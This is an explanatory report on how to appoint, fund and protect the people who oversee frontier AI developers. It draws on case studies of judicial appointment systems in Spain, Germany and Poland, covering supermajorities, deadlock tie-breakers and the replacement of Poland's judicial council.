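# Who Should Appoint the People Who Oversee Frontier AI Developers

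## Appointment, tenure and removal, and who oversees frontier AI now

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Overseeing them means testing the models, checking the companies' safety practices, or enforcing the laws that apply to both. Civil servants, staff of private non-profits and consultancies, and committees inside the companies do this work. Those who appoint and pay these overseers, and can usually remove them, are often governments with a stake in the industry's success or the companies under examination.

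The difficulty is much older than AI. States have long had to find judges who will rule against the state, and later regulators for banks, railways and power companies, and auditors for company accounts. They have tried many ways of choosing these people.

### The parts of an appointment

An appointment involves several decisions, and a rule can settle one of them carefully but leave the others open. One person or body nominates a candidate, another may have to confirm the nominee, and a panel may screen applicants before either of them sees a name. The *appointing authority* is the person or body that makes the final choice of an officeholder, whatever its title. If a panel sends a president one name and the president has to sign, the panel is the appointing authority.

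Albania's Constitutional Court has most of the possible parts of an appointment system. The Venice Commission (2020), the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, described a system in which the president, the parliament and the High Court each appoint three judges and fill any vacancies among their own seats. A separate Justice Appointments Council selects the candidates. Parliament then needs a three-fifths vote, so a party with a bare majority cannot fill even parliament's three seats alone. Rules on qualifications apply even earlier, narrowing the field before anyone votes.

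*Tenure* means how long an officeholder serves, whether a second term is possible, and on what grounds the term can end early. The United Nations' 1985 Basic Principles on the Independence of the Judiciary, quoted by the International Association of Judges (2019), call for guaranteed tenure until a retirement age or the end of the term. A judge with a secure two-year term would meet this standard, so it does not ensure long service. *For-cause removal* means the authorities can dismiss an officeholder only for stated reasons, such as misconduct or neglect of duty. Without such a rule, they can dismiss at will.

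When several people share an office, their terms can be *staggered* to end in different years, so that no single government fills every seat at once. How much protection this gives depends on how long the terms are. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo 2024) uses the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, as its model case. The Fed's seven governors can be removed only for cause and serve staggered 14-year terms. One term ends every two years, so a president who serves four years fills two of the seven seats if every governor serves a full term. Governors often leave early, which gives presidents more seats to fill. On a five-member commission with five-year terms, one ending each year, the same president would fill four of the five seats.

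Pay, budgets and later jobs also affect a regulator's independence. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, surveyed 48 regulators in 26 countries for *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016). The executive branch appointed most of the heads, and parliament appointed them in 15% of cases. Only eight regulators used a search committee to find a new chair. Of the regulators surveyed, 88% had annual budgets, and more than half placed no limits on the jobs that professional staff held before or after. A separate OECD count found that 87% of member countries' energy regulators and 50% of their air transport regulators are independent by law. Legal independence is therefore common, but actual independence shows only in decisions and dismissals, and takes more work to establish.

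### How control gets in

An appointing authority that picks sympathetic people doesn't need to pressure them later, so its control is hard to see. At OpenAI in 2024, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed evidence that a model had dangerous capabilities. The chief executive appointed its members and chair after consulting the board. Caputo pointed out that the board relied on this group for the information it needed to check the chief executive. The board could therefore learn less than it should even if nobody misbehaved.

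The hope of reappointment can weaken the independence of people who may have been quite independent when they started. Until 2010, judges of the European Court of Human Rights served six-year terms and could stand again only if their own government, a regular defendant in their court, put them forward. The member states then switched to a single nine-year term. Probation for new judges raises the same worry, and the Venice Commission's 2007 report on judicial appointments gives it a separate section. Renewable terms of about five years are common for heads of regulatory agencies. A single term has a different drawback, because someone who cannot stay in the post has to think about the next one, and the likeliest employer may be the industry. The Regulatory Review's *Building Independent and Accountable Regulators* (2022) lists "cooling-off periods", during which former regulators may not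 take certain jobs, among the common safeguards.

A regulator whom a president or minister can remove at will has a reason to serve that politician's short-term interests, according to Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Institutional Arrangements*. In April 2026 the US government hired a director for its small AI testing centre and fired that director within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The dismissal shows the next director how little protects them from removal, though it came too quickly to be evidence that a finding had displeased anyone.

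A for-cause rule helps only if the causes are definite and somebody impartial decides whether they apply. In 2010, Ukraine's parliament dismissed a Supreme Court judge, Oleksandr Volkov, for "breach of oath", a stated cause. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2013 that the phrase was too vague and that the bodies handling the case had not been impartial, and it told Ukraine to reinstate him. *Volkov vs. Ukraine and the Venice Commission’s Approach* relies on that case to treat the structural independence of judges as an individual human right.

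Whoever funds an overseer can also put pressure on it. Under the "issuer-pays" model of credit rating, the company that sells a bond pays the agency that rates it, and can switch to another agency next time. The 2008 financial crisis badly damaged public trust in those ratings. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, call this model the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. Public funding can create the same pressure, because a legislature that sets an overseer's budget every year can use it to punish the overseer. The Federal Reserve avoids this by funding itself from interest on securities it holds.

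A good design leaves some of these channels open. Regulation Body of Knowledge contrasts the regulator who serves at will with one who serves for life and controls her own budget. Such a person has little to fear from politicians or industry, but also not much reason to listen to the public.

### Capture and deadlock

An overseer is *captured* when it comes to serve the government, party, profession or firm that it should judge impartially. Scholars of regulation often use the word more narrowly. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss reserve it for regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. According to The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, they are strict because most people who allege capture make no rigorous attempt to show causation. Carpenter concedes in ProMarket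 that "the public interest" is hard to define, and proposes inferring it from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld.

The narrow definition of capture leaves out too much when applied to courts, because the captor is usually a government or a party, and sometimes the judges' own profession. But a claim of capture still needs evidence. Sharing the views of the president who chose her does not show that a judge is captured. The most informative cases are those where the law supports one outcome and the appointing authority would benefit from another.

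*Deadlock* means that posts stay empty, or that a body cannot decide, because those who must agree do not. It is most severe when a body loses its *quorum*, the number of members who must be in office or present before it may act. The five-member commission described earlier, with one term ending each year, might need three members to act. If confirmations stop and members must leave when their terms end, the third departure leaves too few members to make any lawful decision. Something similar happened in Albania, where vetting for corruption emptied most of the Constitutional Court and replacements came slowly. The Venice Commission (2020) explained that it could not stand in for a "paralysed" court.

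Guarding against one of these dangers tends to bring on the other. The usual guard against capture is to require more people to agree, by adding a second chamber, a screening panel or a *supermajority*, a required share of votes above one half. The Venice Commission's *Joint Opinion on the 2020 Amendments to the Electoral Legislation* in Hungary says a supermajority is meant to force the majority and opposition to seek broad agreement, and that it fails to do so if a ruling coalition already holds the supermajority and does not seek it. When no side holds one, each side has a veto, which makes it hard to force through a one-sided choice but also hard to make any choice.

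If both sides want a post filled, they can normally agree on somebody. Deadlock is more likely when one side benefits from blocking an appointment. If judges stay on until their successors arrive, a party that likes a court's present membership gains by blocking replacements. A government that would rather have no overseer gains by blocking every candidate, and the vacancy can then weaken oversight as much as capture would, without anyone having to corrupt an officeholder.

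Designers therefore add a tie-breaker. In 2022, a Council of Europe roundtable recommended that parliaments electing members of judicial councils (bodies that appoint, promote or discipline judges) use both a supermajority that involves the opposition and an effective way to break deadlocks. But whoever benefits from the tie-breaker has less reason to compromise before it applies. Georgia's parliament, where the ruling party had a simple majority, adopted a fallback that would eventually let a simple majority fill vacancies on the national election commission. The Venice Commission judged the amendments plainly inadequate for securing consensus. In Albania, if parliament fails to choose among the three ranked candidates, the top-ranked candidate takes the seat, so delay leaves the choice to the screening council. Spain's judicial council had no such default. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *Setting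 Standards on Judicial Councils* describes a prolonged deadlock there, which ended when the two main parties reached an agreement in 2024 with the European Commission's help.

### Who does the overseeing in December 2026

A regulator can give orders. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Auditors and evaluators examine and report, but cannot make a company act on their findings. Auditors in the strict sense compare a company's practices with a standard, while evaluators test the model itself. Both need access, which companies currently grant to evaluators at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, according to Nguyen and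 colleagues.

This distinction is not the same as the one between public and private bodies, since a government office may have no power beyond testing. A captured regulator fails to issue orders, while a captured auditor issues reassurance that other people rely on, which may well be worse than having no auditor. Deadlock mostly threatens public bodies, because a company that picks its own evaluator doesn't need anyone else's vote.

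The European AI Office comes closest to a full regulator of frontier AI. It is part of the European Commission, which chooses its staff, and it made its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The United States has no federal counterpart, and the bills that would create one have not passed. It does have a testing centre in the Commerce Department, founded as the AI Safety Institute and now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British government counterpart receives, according to ABC News. Its last permanent director resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026), and the head of its parent institute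 is filling in. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. California's law makes companies disclose their safety practices and gives state bodies the means to verify them, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). The state's elected attorney general enforces it. Private evaluators do much of the remaining work at the companies' invitation. The best known is METR, a non-profit that says it takes no money from frontier developers. Its staff now have close to employee-level access at Anthropic.

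Private oversight is the least settled part of the current system. At the end of September six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House commitment to independent audits and board-level review. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Lawmakers in California and dozens of countries want to make such audits compulsory (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). It is still undecided who would perform them. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the companies. Others answered that the field has always been small, and that people from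 the developers are the ones who know how to test a model.

### Why look at courts

AI oversight is too new to show how these arrangements work over time, but courts have a long enough history to do so. A government constantly appears before judges whom it or its predecessors helped appoint, and those judges must be able to rule against it. An AI overseer who owes the job to a government or company with an interest in the result is in a similar position, although a court does not need a litigant's permission to examine the evidence. The design questions are also similar. A Council of Europe report on the independence of judges covers appointing bodies, length of tenure, removal, pay and budgets, nearly the same list that the OECD uses for regulators.

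Many countries have also changed their rules for choosing judges, some more than once, so researchers can compare the same court before and after a change. But governments tend to rewrite these rules when they are already losing in court, so if judges rule for the government more often afterwards, the cause may be the new rule or the conflict that led to it.

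## Spain and Germany: appointment by a parliamentary supermajority

In Spain and Germany, parliament fills some of the most important judicial posts by a majority so large that a government normally needs votes from its opponents. Spain's two main parties could not agree for five and a half years. German parties have mostly agreed, and when one nomination collapsed in July 2025, they filled the seat in September. Germany requires the larger majority, so the size of the majority can't explain the difference.

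### How Spain's council outlived its term

Spain's General Council of the Judiciary chooses the country's senior judges, so whoever controls it can influence the courts long after its members have left. Its 20 members, 12 judges and eight other experienced lawyers, serve for five years. Congress (the lower house) and the Senate elect all 20 by three-fifths votes, and the members choose a president, who also heads the Supreme Court.

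The constitution requires that majority only for the eight lawyers. It leaves the method of choosing the 12 judges to an organic law, a type of statute that needs an absolute majority in Congress. At first, judges elected those 12 themselves, and conservative candidates won every seat in 1980, according to Romero (2026) in *Una justicia (todavía más) a la derecha*. Parliament took over the choice in 1985.

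The term of the council elected in 2013 ended in December 2018. Parliament could not reach the three-fifths majority needed to approve replacements, according to International IDEA's *Agreement reached to renew judicial service commission, ending five-year stalemate* (2024). There was no tie-breaker, so the old members stayed on. Parliament had chosen them when the conservative People's Party (PP) had a majority in both houses, but the PP had lost the government to the Socialists six months before the term ended. The expired council kept making senior appointments for more than two years, so the delay benefited the PP.

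The Socialist-led majority tried to end that advantage with *Ley Orgánica 4/2021, de 29 de marzo* (BOE, 2021), which limited the powers of a council whose term had expired. Such a council could no longer fill seats on the Supreme Court or propose members of the Constitutional Court. *Escrito CGPJ sobre nombramientos* (2021), a legal submission from the following month, argued that the ban covered every discretionary appointment. It noted that several selections, some for the Supreme Court, were already under way and that the law made no transitional arrangement for them. From then until July 2024, nobody could lawfully fill the seats of Supreme Court judges who retired.

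A year later, the ban was causing trouble for the government too. The council proposes two members of the Constitutional Court, whose seats were due for renewal together with two that the government fills. According to the preamble to the 2022 law in BOE (2022), the council now had no legal power to make its proposals. Parliament restored that power and left the rest of the ban in place. Fifty deputies from Vox, a party to the right of the PP, had meanwhile challenged the 2021 law, and the Constitutional Court upheld it in Tribunal Constitucional's *Sentencia 128/2023, de 2 de octubre de 2023* (2023).

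The ban did not bring the parties to an agreement, and the deadlock lasted another three years. A council that could not appoint anyone was worse for the PP than one that appointed conservatives, but it was still better for the party than a new council with a majority for the other side. The law took away the reward for delay, but it harmed the courts, which had to work with fewer judges, and the people waiting for their rulings.

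### What each side said about the delay

A PP speaker explained the refusal in a debate recorded by the Congreso de los Diputados. The speaker said the government had done things no Spanish government had done before, including appointing two of its own former senior officials to the Constitutional Court and promoting a law "to exchange impunity for power", meaning the amnesty for Catalan separatists. The PP would therefore not sign the usual renewal agreement with it.

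Another speaker, in a committee of the Congreso de los Diputados, said that the delay was deliberate and that the PP had used it to put conservatives into the high courts and other senior posts that the council fills. The Socialist prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, treated the delay as a breach of constitutional duty. El Cronista's *Renovación del Poder Judicial* reported that he called it "more than five years of constitutional anomaly" on the day the new members took office.

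Neither account explains the whole period. The amnesty and the two Constitutional Court appointments came years after the council's term had ended, so they can't be why the PP held out in 2019. The charge that the PP was packing the courts fits those early years well, but much less well after March 2021, when the council could no longer make the appointments in question. The PP seems to have had one good reason to wait at first and a different one later, which may be why changing the rules halfway through achieved so little.

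### The 2024 agreement and what followed

The parties reached a deal on 25 June 2024, after five months of talks mediated by the European Commission, according to Catalan News' *Socialists and PP agree to renew Spain's top judicial body* (2024). The Diplomat in Spain noted that three earlier negotiations had failed. PP and PSOE's *Acuerdo PP PSOE* (2024) scheduled the votes on the new council, a vacancy in the Constitutional Court and a reform law for the same week of July, "ideally the same day", so that neither party had to deliver its half first and trust the other to follow.

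The Socialists and the PP each proposed ten of the new members, according to El Cronista's *Hubo acuerdo entre socialistas y conservadores*. The reform law (BOE, 2024) requires future candidates to appear before a parliamentary committee and each chamber to elect a substitute for every member. It also requires three-fifths of the council's members to agree on senior appointments. The PP presented the three-fifths rule as a guarantee that no group could impose itself on the others (El Cronista, *Tras cinco años y medio de bloqueo*).

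The rule also moved the veto from parliament into the council, which had ten members from each side. Spain had ended the deadlock over who sits on the council, but a smaller one developed over the council's own appointments. González (2026) reported in *Isabel Perelló lanza un ultimátum al CGPJ para desbloquear seis nombramientos* that six Supreme Court posts were still empty in October 2026 and that the council's president, Isabel Perelló, was pressing members to agree on them "in the coming days". Two weeks later, the council was no closer to filling them.

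The parties also postponed deciding how to elect council members. The new council was to propose a system within six months (Cué and Gómez, *Fin al bloqueo judicial*, 2024). More than two years later, parliament still elects all 20 members. In June 2026 the PP registered a bill to let judges choose members, but admitted that it would not pass before the election (Qué!, *El PP presenta su reforma del CGPJ*, 2026).

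With 98% of the votes counted in that election, held on 29 November, the PP had 133 of the 350 seats in Congress and Vox had 52, according to Xinhua's *Spain's right-wing parties secure majority of lower house seats* (2026). Their 185 seats are 25 short of the three-fifths needed to elect council members, but nine more than the absolute majority needed to change the law on who elects the 12 judges. The PP's leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, has promised to make that change, as Romero reported on 6 December.

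Feijóo has a respectable argument, since the Council of Europe recommends that judges choose at least half the members of such councils. But if conservatives won every seat chosen by judges, as they did in 1980, they would hold 12 of the 20 seats. That is the three-fifths majority that the 2024 law requires for senior appointments, which is meant to prevent either side from acting alone.

### Germany's two-thirds rule

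Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can strike down acts of parliament. Its 16 judges sit in two panels of eight, called senates. The Bundestag, the directly elected chamber of parliament, elects half of each senate, and the Bundesrat, which represents the governments of the federal states, elects the other half. Judges serve one term of 12 years or until they turn 68, whichever comes first, and cannot be re-elected. The court's *Tasks & organisation* describes the ban on re-election as a protection for their independence.

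Germany's Bundestag and Bundesrat each elect Federal Constitutional Court judges by a two-thirds majority. In the Bundestag, a 12-member committee must first propose a candidate with at least eight votes, according to *Law on the Federal Constitutional Court*, ACE Project's English text of the statute. The full chamber then votes by secret ballot, without debate. If all 630 members vote, the candidate needs 420 votes.

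No single party comes near that number, so the larger ones share the seats by custom. They take turns naming candidates, roughly in proportion to their strength, and vote for one another's nominees unless they find one intolerable. No statute allots these turns, and the far-right AfD does not get one. When members of parliament asked in 2025 about the legal basis of this "established procedure", the federal government cited the statutory rules on the vote itself (Bundestag, 2025).

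### The amendment of December 2024

Until 2024, most of these rules were set only by ordinary statute. A government with a simple majority could have added a third senate and filled it, or shortened the judges' terms. Four party groups from the government and the opposition introduced a constitutional amendment on 24 September 2024. The Bundestag passed it unchanged on 19 December, and the Bundesrat consented the next day (Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 93 und 94)* (2024)).

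Under the amendment, the constitution sets out the court's two senates of eight judges, the equal split of appointments between the chambers of parliament, the 12-year term, the age limit and the ban on re-election. It also keeps judges in office after their terms end until their successors take over. The explanatory text of the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 93 und 94)* (2024) refers to attempts in some European countries to undermine constitutional courts, and says that a simple majority can no longer change these rules.

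The amendment also allows parliament to let one chamber elect a judge when the other is deadlocked. A companion law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesverfassungsgerichtsgesetzes und des Untersuchungsausschussgesetzes*, which the Bundestag passed the same day, sets the timetable. Suppose a judge's term ends on 1 January and the Bundestag must fill the seat.

1. The Bundestag has two months, until 1 March, to elect a successor.
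2. If it fails, the eldest member of its selection committee must ask the Court for names. The Court can also send names unprompted, so the committee cannot block the process by keeping quiet. For a single seat it proposes three candidates, and the Bundestag is free to ignore them.
3. The Court's proposal starts a clock of three months. If the Court takes a month to make the proposal, the clock runs out around 1 July.
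4. From then on either chamber may elect, still by two-thirds, and whichever succeeds first fills the seat.

The judge then counts as the Bundestag's choice, so the seat returns to the Bundestag when that judge leaves. The Bundestag drafters put the whole period at about six months, which they described as a compromise between giving the first chamber a fair chance and avoiding long vacancies.

This tie-breaker keeps the two-thirds threshold, whereas Georgia's fallback for its election commission lowers it. A party therefore gains by waiting only if it expects a better result in the other chamber. But a group that can block both chambers can block the appointment indefinitely.

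The two-thirds requirement and the substitute-chamber timetable remain in the ordinary statute, not in the new constitutional text. An earlier draft published by the Niedersächsisches Justizministerium, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes*, would have required the Bundesrat's consent to any change in that statute, but the adopted version dropped this protection. Karpenstein's *Stellungnahme*, submitted to the Bundestag as written evidence, quoted a warning from the 1960s that ordinary legislation gave parliament a "dangerous influence" over the Court's ability to function. The amendment removed much of that danger, but a bare majority could still pass a law allowing a bare majority to elect judges. Spain's 12 judicial seats are exposed in much the same way, and a likely future government there has already announced that it will change how they are filled through ordinary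 legislation.

### The Brosius-Gersdorf nomination

The first serious trouble came in July 2025, seven months after the amendment, when the Bundestag had three seats to fill. The governing coalition of the conservative CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD) was far short of two-thirds. Even with the Greens it needed a few more votes, which could come only from the Left Party or the AfD.

One of the SPD's candidates was Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf, a law professor. The selection committee proposed her on 7 July with the required majority (Bundestag, *Wahl einer Richterin oder eines Richters des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2025). A right-wing media campaign against her followed (Reuters, *German parliament appoints three new judges to Constitutional Court*, 2025), and the CDU/CSU withdrew the support it had promised. The Bundestag postponed the election at the last minute and never voted on her,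 according to *Il Bundestag elegge tre nuovi giudici costituzionali* (2025), a note by Italy's constitutional court. Many reports wrongly say that the Bundestag rejected her.

Brosius-Gersdorf withdrew in August, and the SPD replaced her with Sigrid Emmenegger, a judge at the Federal Administrative Court. On 25 September the Bundestag elected Emmenegger with 446 votes, the SPD's other candidate, Ann-Katrin Kaufhold, with 440, and the CDU/CSU's Günter Spinner with 424. Spinner had four more votes than he would have needed if every member had voted. The election came 80 days after the committee's proposal, and the Bundesrat did not step in.

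The federal government saw no need for further change and told parliament in October 2026 that the existing rules had worked well (Bundestag's *Keine Änderung bei Verfassungsrichterwahl geplant* (2026)).

### Why one country froze

German parties had been electing judges by two-thirds majorities for decades before the substitute-chamber rule was introduced in December 2024, so the rule doesn't explain the difference between Germany and Spain. Nor does the fact that Spain's members stayed in office after their terms expired, since German judges do the same.

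The number of seats at stake in one bargain explains more. Spain replaces the whole council at once, so a single deal decides which side has more influence over judicial appointments for five years. A party that expects a bad deal has a strong reason to refuse it. Germany was filling three of 16 seats. A party that blocks a rival's candidate gains little, because the judge who stays on has only one of eight votes in a senate, and the party's own candidate has to wait too. Spinner, the CDU/CSU's nominee, waited until September because of the quarrel over Brosius-Gersdorf. Germany's parties also know that they will need each other's votes again within a year or two.

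This works only if parties willing to trade hold two-thirds of the seats between them. In the eastern state of Thuringia, the AfD has more than a third of the seats in the state parliament, so no two-thirds vote can pass without it. By June 2026 important judicial committees were still unfilled (ntv's *Bekommt Thüringen bald den ersten AfD-Verfassungsrichter?* (2026)), and two seats on the state's constitutional court were about to fall vacant. The parties put together a package in which the AfD would name a judge, but in October it began to collapse because the AfD had no candidate (ntv's *Verfassungsrichter gesucht* (2026)). Thuringia has the same legal culture as the rest of Germany and much the same voting rule, so its troubles suggest that federal appointments succeeded mainly because of the custom of sharing them among parties.

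Spain had such a custom too. The two parties had shared out earlier councils between them, and the PP speaker who defended the refusal spoke of renewal agreements "like the usual ones". But the law did not oblige either party to continue. Germany's smaller bargains make a refusal less rewarding, but they would not stop a large party that had decided to refuse everything.

### Moderates or party quotas

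Supporters of supermajorities say that they keep out extreme candidates, because a nominee has to be acceptable to the other side. The Federal Constitutional Court makes a slightly different claim, that the two-thirds rule makes its senates "well-balanced". A senate of four committed conservatives and four committed socialists would be balanced without containing a single moderate. Critics argue that two parties that need each other's votes can get this result by each filling half the seats and not questioning the other's choices, instead of looking for candidates they both like.

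The Spanish council looks much like the one critics describe. The parties took ten seats each. On 28 October 2026 the council voted 12 to 9 on who should sit on its internal committees. The majority consisted of all ten conservative members, the president and one member chosen by the left-wing party Sumar (Rodríguez Corchado, 2026, *El reparto de Perelló con cuatro mujeres en la Comisión Permanente*). So 19 of the 20 members chosen by the parties voted with their bloc. Loyalty should be strongest in a vote like this, about sharing out power, and votes on individual judges might look different. But the six empty Supreme Court seats give little reason to expect a large difference.

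German parties also have quotas, and everyone knows which party named which judge. But in Germany each side can actually block the other's nominee. Brosius-Gersdorf had her party's nomination and the committee's approval, and she still was not appointed. One reason is probably that Bundestag members vote on each candidate separately by secret ballot, so party leaders who agree on three names cannot make their members keep to the deal. In Spain the parties agreed on a full list of 20, and rejecting one name would have meant reopening the whole deal.

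It is harder to say whether the German veto produces moderates. Christian Rath, writing in the newspaper taz, called Emmenegger a clever choice because she had taken few public positions. Someone with no record of controversial opinions may be a moderate, or may just have kept quiet. A rule that favours such people also works against scholars who have argued openly about difficult questions, even though doing so is most of a law professor's job. Settling the question would require comparing the judges' rulings with the positions of the parties that named them, not just looking at a fight over a nomination.

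The party label probably does less harm in Germany. A judge named by the SPD serves up to 12 years and cannot serve a second term, so once the judge is elected, the party has little left to offer or threaten.

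## Poland: a change in who chooses the judicial council

Poland did the opposite of what Spain's likely next government plans. In December 2017, parliament took the power to choose the judicial council's 15 judge members from judges and gave it to its own lower house. Polish and European courts later found that the resulting council was not independent, and a new government managed to replace it in May 2026. By then, presidents had appointed about 3,000 judges through it, and Poland still has not agreed on how to decide which of them may stay.

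### The council and the law of December 2017

The National Council of the Judiciary selects candidates for judgeships, and the president of Poland appoints them. Fifteen of its 25 members are judges. The other ten are the presidents of the two highest courts, the justice minister, a delegate of the country's president and six members of parliament, as Bodnar (2026) explains in *The National Council of the Judiciary in Poland*. Adam Bodnar was justice minister from 2023 to 2025 and tried to repair the council, so this account comes from one side of the dispute.

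Poland's constitution provides for 15 council members "chosen from amongst the judges" but doesn't specify who chooses them. Judges had normally chosen them since the council was created in 1989. Law and Justice, the national-conservative party that won the presidency and parliament in 2015, used this gap to pass a law on 8 December 2017 that gave the choice to the Sejm, the lower house, for four-year terms. The Sejm first needs a three-fifths majority to approve a list of candidates, but if that vote fails, an absolute majority is enough. Every parliamentary group can put at least one candidate on the list, but a party with a majority doesn't need to negotiate over the rest.

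Before the change, politicians and their delegates held eight of the 25 seats. Afterwards they held or filled 23, all but the two held by court presidents. Bodnar writes that the judges who stood in 2018 had "often vague" ties to politicians. Vague ties are weak evidence about any particular member, and the courts relied more on how the council was formed.

The law also ended the terms of the sitting judge members. Jan Grzęda, a judge of the Supreme Administrative Court, had won a four-year term in January 2016. His term ended on 6 March 2018, the day the Sejm elected the new members, and he received no official notice. The government relied on a 2017 ruling by the Constitutional Court that all judge members should share one joint term. That court's membership was disputed because the Sejm had elected three of its judges in December 2015 to seats that the previous Sejm had already filled,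 as the European Court of Human Rights recounts in *Grzęda v. Poland* (2022). But parliament could have introduced a joint term without ending anyone's term early, for instance by giving some new members a shorter first term.

### The case for the change, and the courts' answer

Law and Justice argued that judges had become a self-selecting group. Judges elected most of the council, and the council chose new judges. Waldemar Żurek, the current justice minister, called this a distortion in remarks published in 300polityka's *To przekłamanie, że sędziowie wybierają się sami* (2026), and pointed to the council members who owe their seats to general elections. But the complaint had some merit, because those members were always a minority under the old system and the judges on the council could outvote them if they agreed among themselves.

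The party also pointed abroad, above all to Spain's parliamentary vote, though that vote has no fallback to a smaller majority.

The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, addressed this argument in *A.K. and others* (2019). It accepted that politicians may choose members of a judicial council and that each feature of the Polish system might be unobjectionable alone. But a national court had to consider the features together, including that parliament had cut short the previous members' terms, that a political body had chosen the new ones, and whether the council had since acted independently of the government. If together these gave people reasonable doubts about the independence of the judges the council recommended, those judges could not hear cases involving EU law.

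The Court of Justice left the finding of fact to Poland's Supreme Court. Within weeks that court ruled that the council was "not an impartial and independent body", according to Notes from Poland's *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges* (2026). This answers the comparison with Spain well, but a test that depends on a combination of facts gives a government little guidance before it legislates.

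The European Court of Human Rights based its rulings on the litigant's right to a "tribunal established by law". In *Reczkowicz v. Poland* (2021) it held that the Supreme Court's new Disciplinary Chamber was not such a tribunal, because its judges had been appointed through a council that lacked independence. It reached the same result for the Chamber of Extraordinary Review and Public Affairs in *Dolińska-Ficek and Ozimek* (2021), and extended the reasoning to the Supreme Court's civil judges in *Advance Pharma* (2022). On this reasoning a litigant doesn't have to show that a judge was biased, because the defect lies in the judge's appointment.

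*Wałęsa v. Poland* (2023) shows why the route of appointment might matter to the person in court. Lech Wałęsa, a former president of Poland and a critic of the government, had won a final defamation judgment in 2011. Years later the prosecutor general, who was also the justice minister, challenged the judgment through a new "extraordinary appeal", and the Extraordinary Review chamber overturned it. The Strasbourg court found violations and issued a pilot judgment, telling Poland to fix the underlying system and putting similar cases on hold in the meantime.

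### Ending terms by statute

In *Grzęda*, the Grand Chamber ruled against Poland by 16 votes to 1 because Grzęda had no court in which to challenge the loss of the seat. Poland said that its law gave council members no such right. The judges replied that a council that helps appoint judges needs protection from the government and parliament, so its members should have safeguards similar to those of a judge facing dismissal. Żurek, another member of the old council, won a similar case later that year.

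Neither of them got the seat back. The *Grzęda* judgment came four years after the term was cut short and more than two years after it would have ended, and in the meantime the new council was recommending judges.

Another law of December 2017 lowered the retirement age of Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, which would have removed about a third of them, including the court's president. The European Commission sued, and in December 2018 the Court of Justice suspended the provisions while it considered the case. Parliament then let the judges return and applied the lower age only to those who joined the court from 2019. In June 2019 the Court of Justice confirmed that applying the change to sitting judges had broken EU law. The early order helped these judges more than a stronger judgment helped Grzęda, because they could still get their posts back.

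Later orders worked less well. In 2019 parliament made it a disciplinary offence for judges to question appointments made through the new council. The Disciplinary Chamber suspended one judge, Paweł Juszczyszyn, for checking the independence of a colleague appointed that way, and the European Court of Human Rights condemned the suspension in *Juszczyszyn v. Poland* (2022). The Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend several of the disciplinary rules, and in October 2021 it imposed a penalty of €1 million a day for not complying. That same month the Polish Constitutional Court held that parts of the EU treaties, as the European judges read them, were incompatible with the constitution. In March 2022 it said the same about parts of the fair-trial article of the European Convention on Human Rights, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland violated rights of judge removed as part of government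 reforms* (2022). Polish judges could now no longer comply with both the European rulings and those of the Constitutional Court.

### Replacing the council without changing the law

Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023, but its allies kept the presidency. In June 2024 the new coalition passed a law returning the choice of the 15 members to judges. President Andrzej Duda sent it to the Constitutional Court without signing it, and it never took effect. Parliament passed another such law in January 2026. Duda's successor, Karol Nawrocki, vetoed it on 19 February and proposed his own bill, as Rzeczpospolita's *Prezydent zawetował reformę Krajowej Rady Sądownictwa* (2026) reported. The coalition lacks the three-fifths of votes in the Sejm needed to override a veto.

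The sitting members' terms were due to end in May, and the 2017 law still let the Sejm choose their successors. On 27 February the majority passed a resolution promising to follow the judges' preferences. Sixty judges stood for election. Assemblies across the country voted in April, with a turnout of about 60%, and each successful candidate received between 3,300 and 4,200 votes, according to Bodnar.

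The Sejm could not simply elect the judges' top 15, because the law's rule on nominations gave two opposition parties, Law and Justice and the Confederation, the right to put one name each on the list. The coalition accepted both names. One was Łukasz Piebiak, whom Bodnar calls the architect of the earlier reforms. The other 13 places went to candidates the judges had backed.

Law and Justice, which had written the rules, then asked the Constitutional Court to stop the election. One of the court's judges had headed the parliamentary committee responsible for the law in 2017. The court issued an order on 12 May, but the Sejm voted three days later. Polskie Radio's *Poland's parliament elects judges to key judicial body* (2026) described the order as suspending the whole process. Bodnar argues that it covered only the absolute-majority fallback, which the Sejm did not need. Law and Justice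 boycotted the vote, and because the threshold depends on the number of votes cast, the list needed only 155 votes. It got 235, with 18 against. If the party had attended and voted no, the coalition would probably have needed the fallback that the court had suspended.

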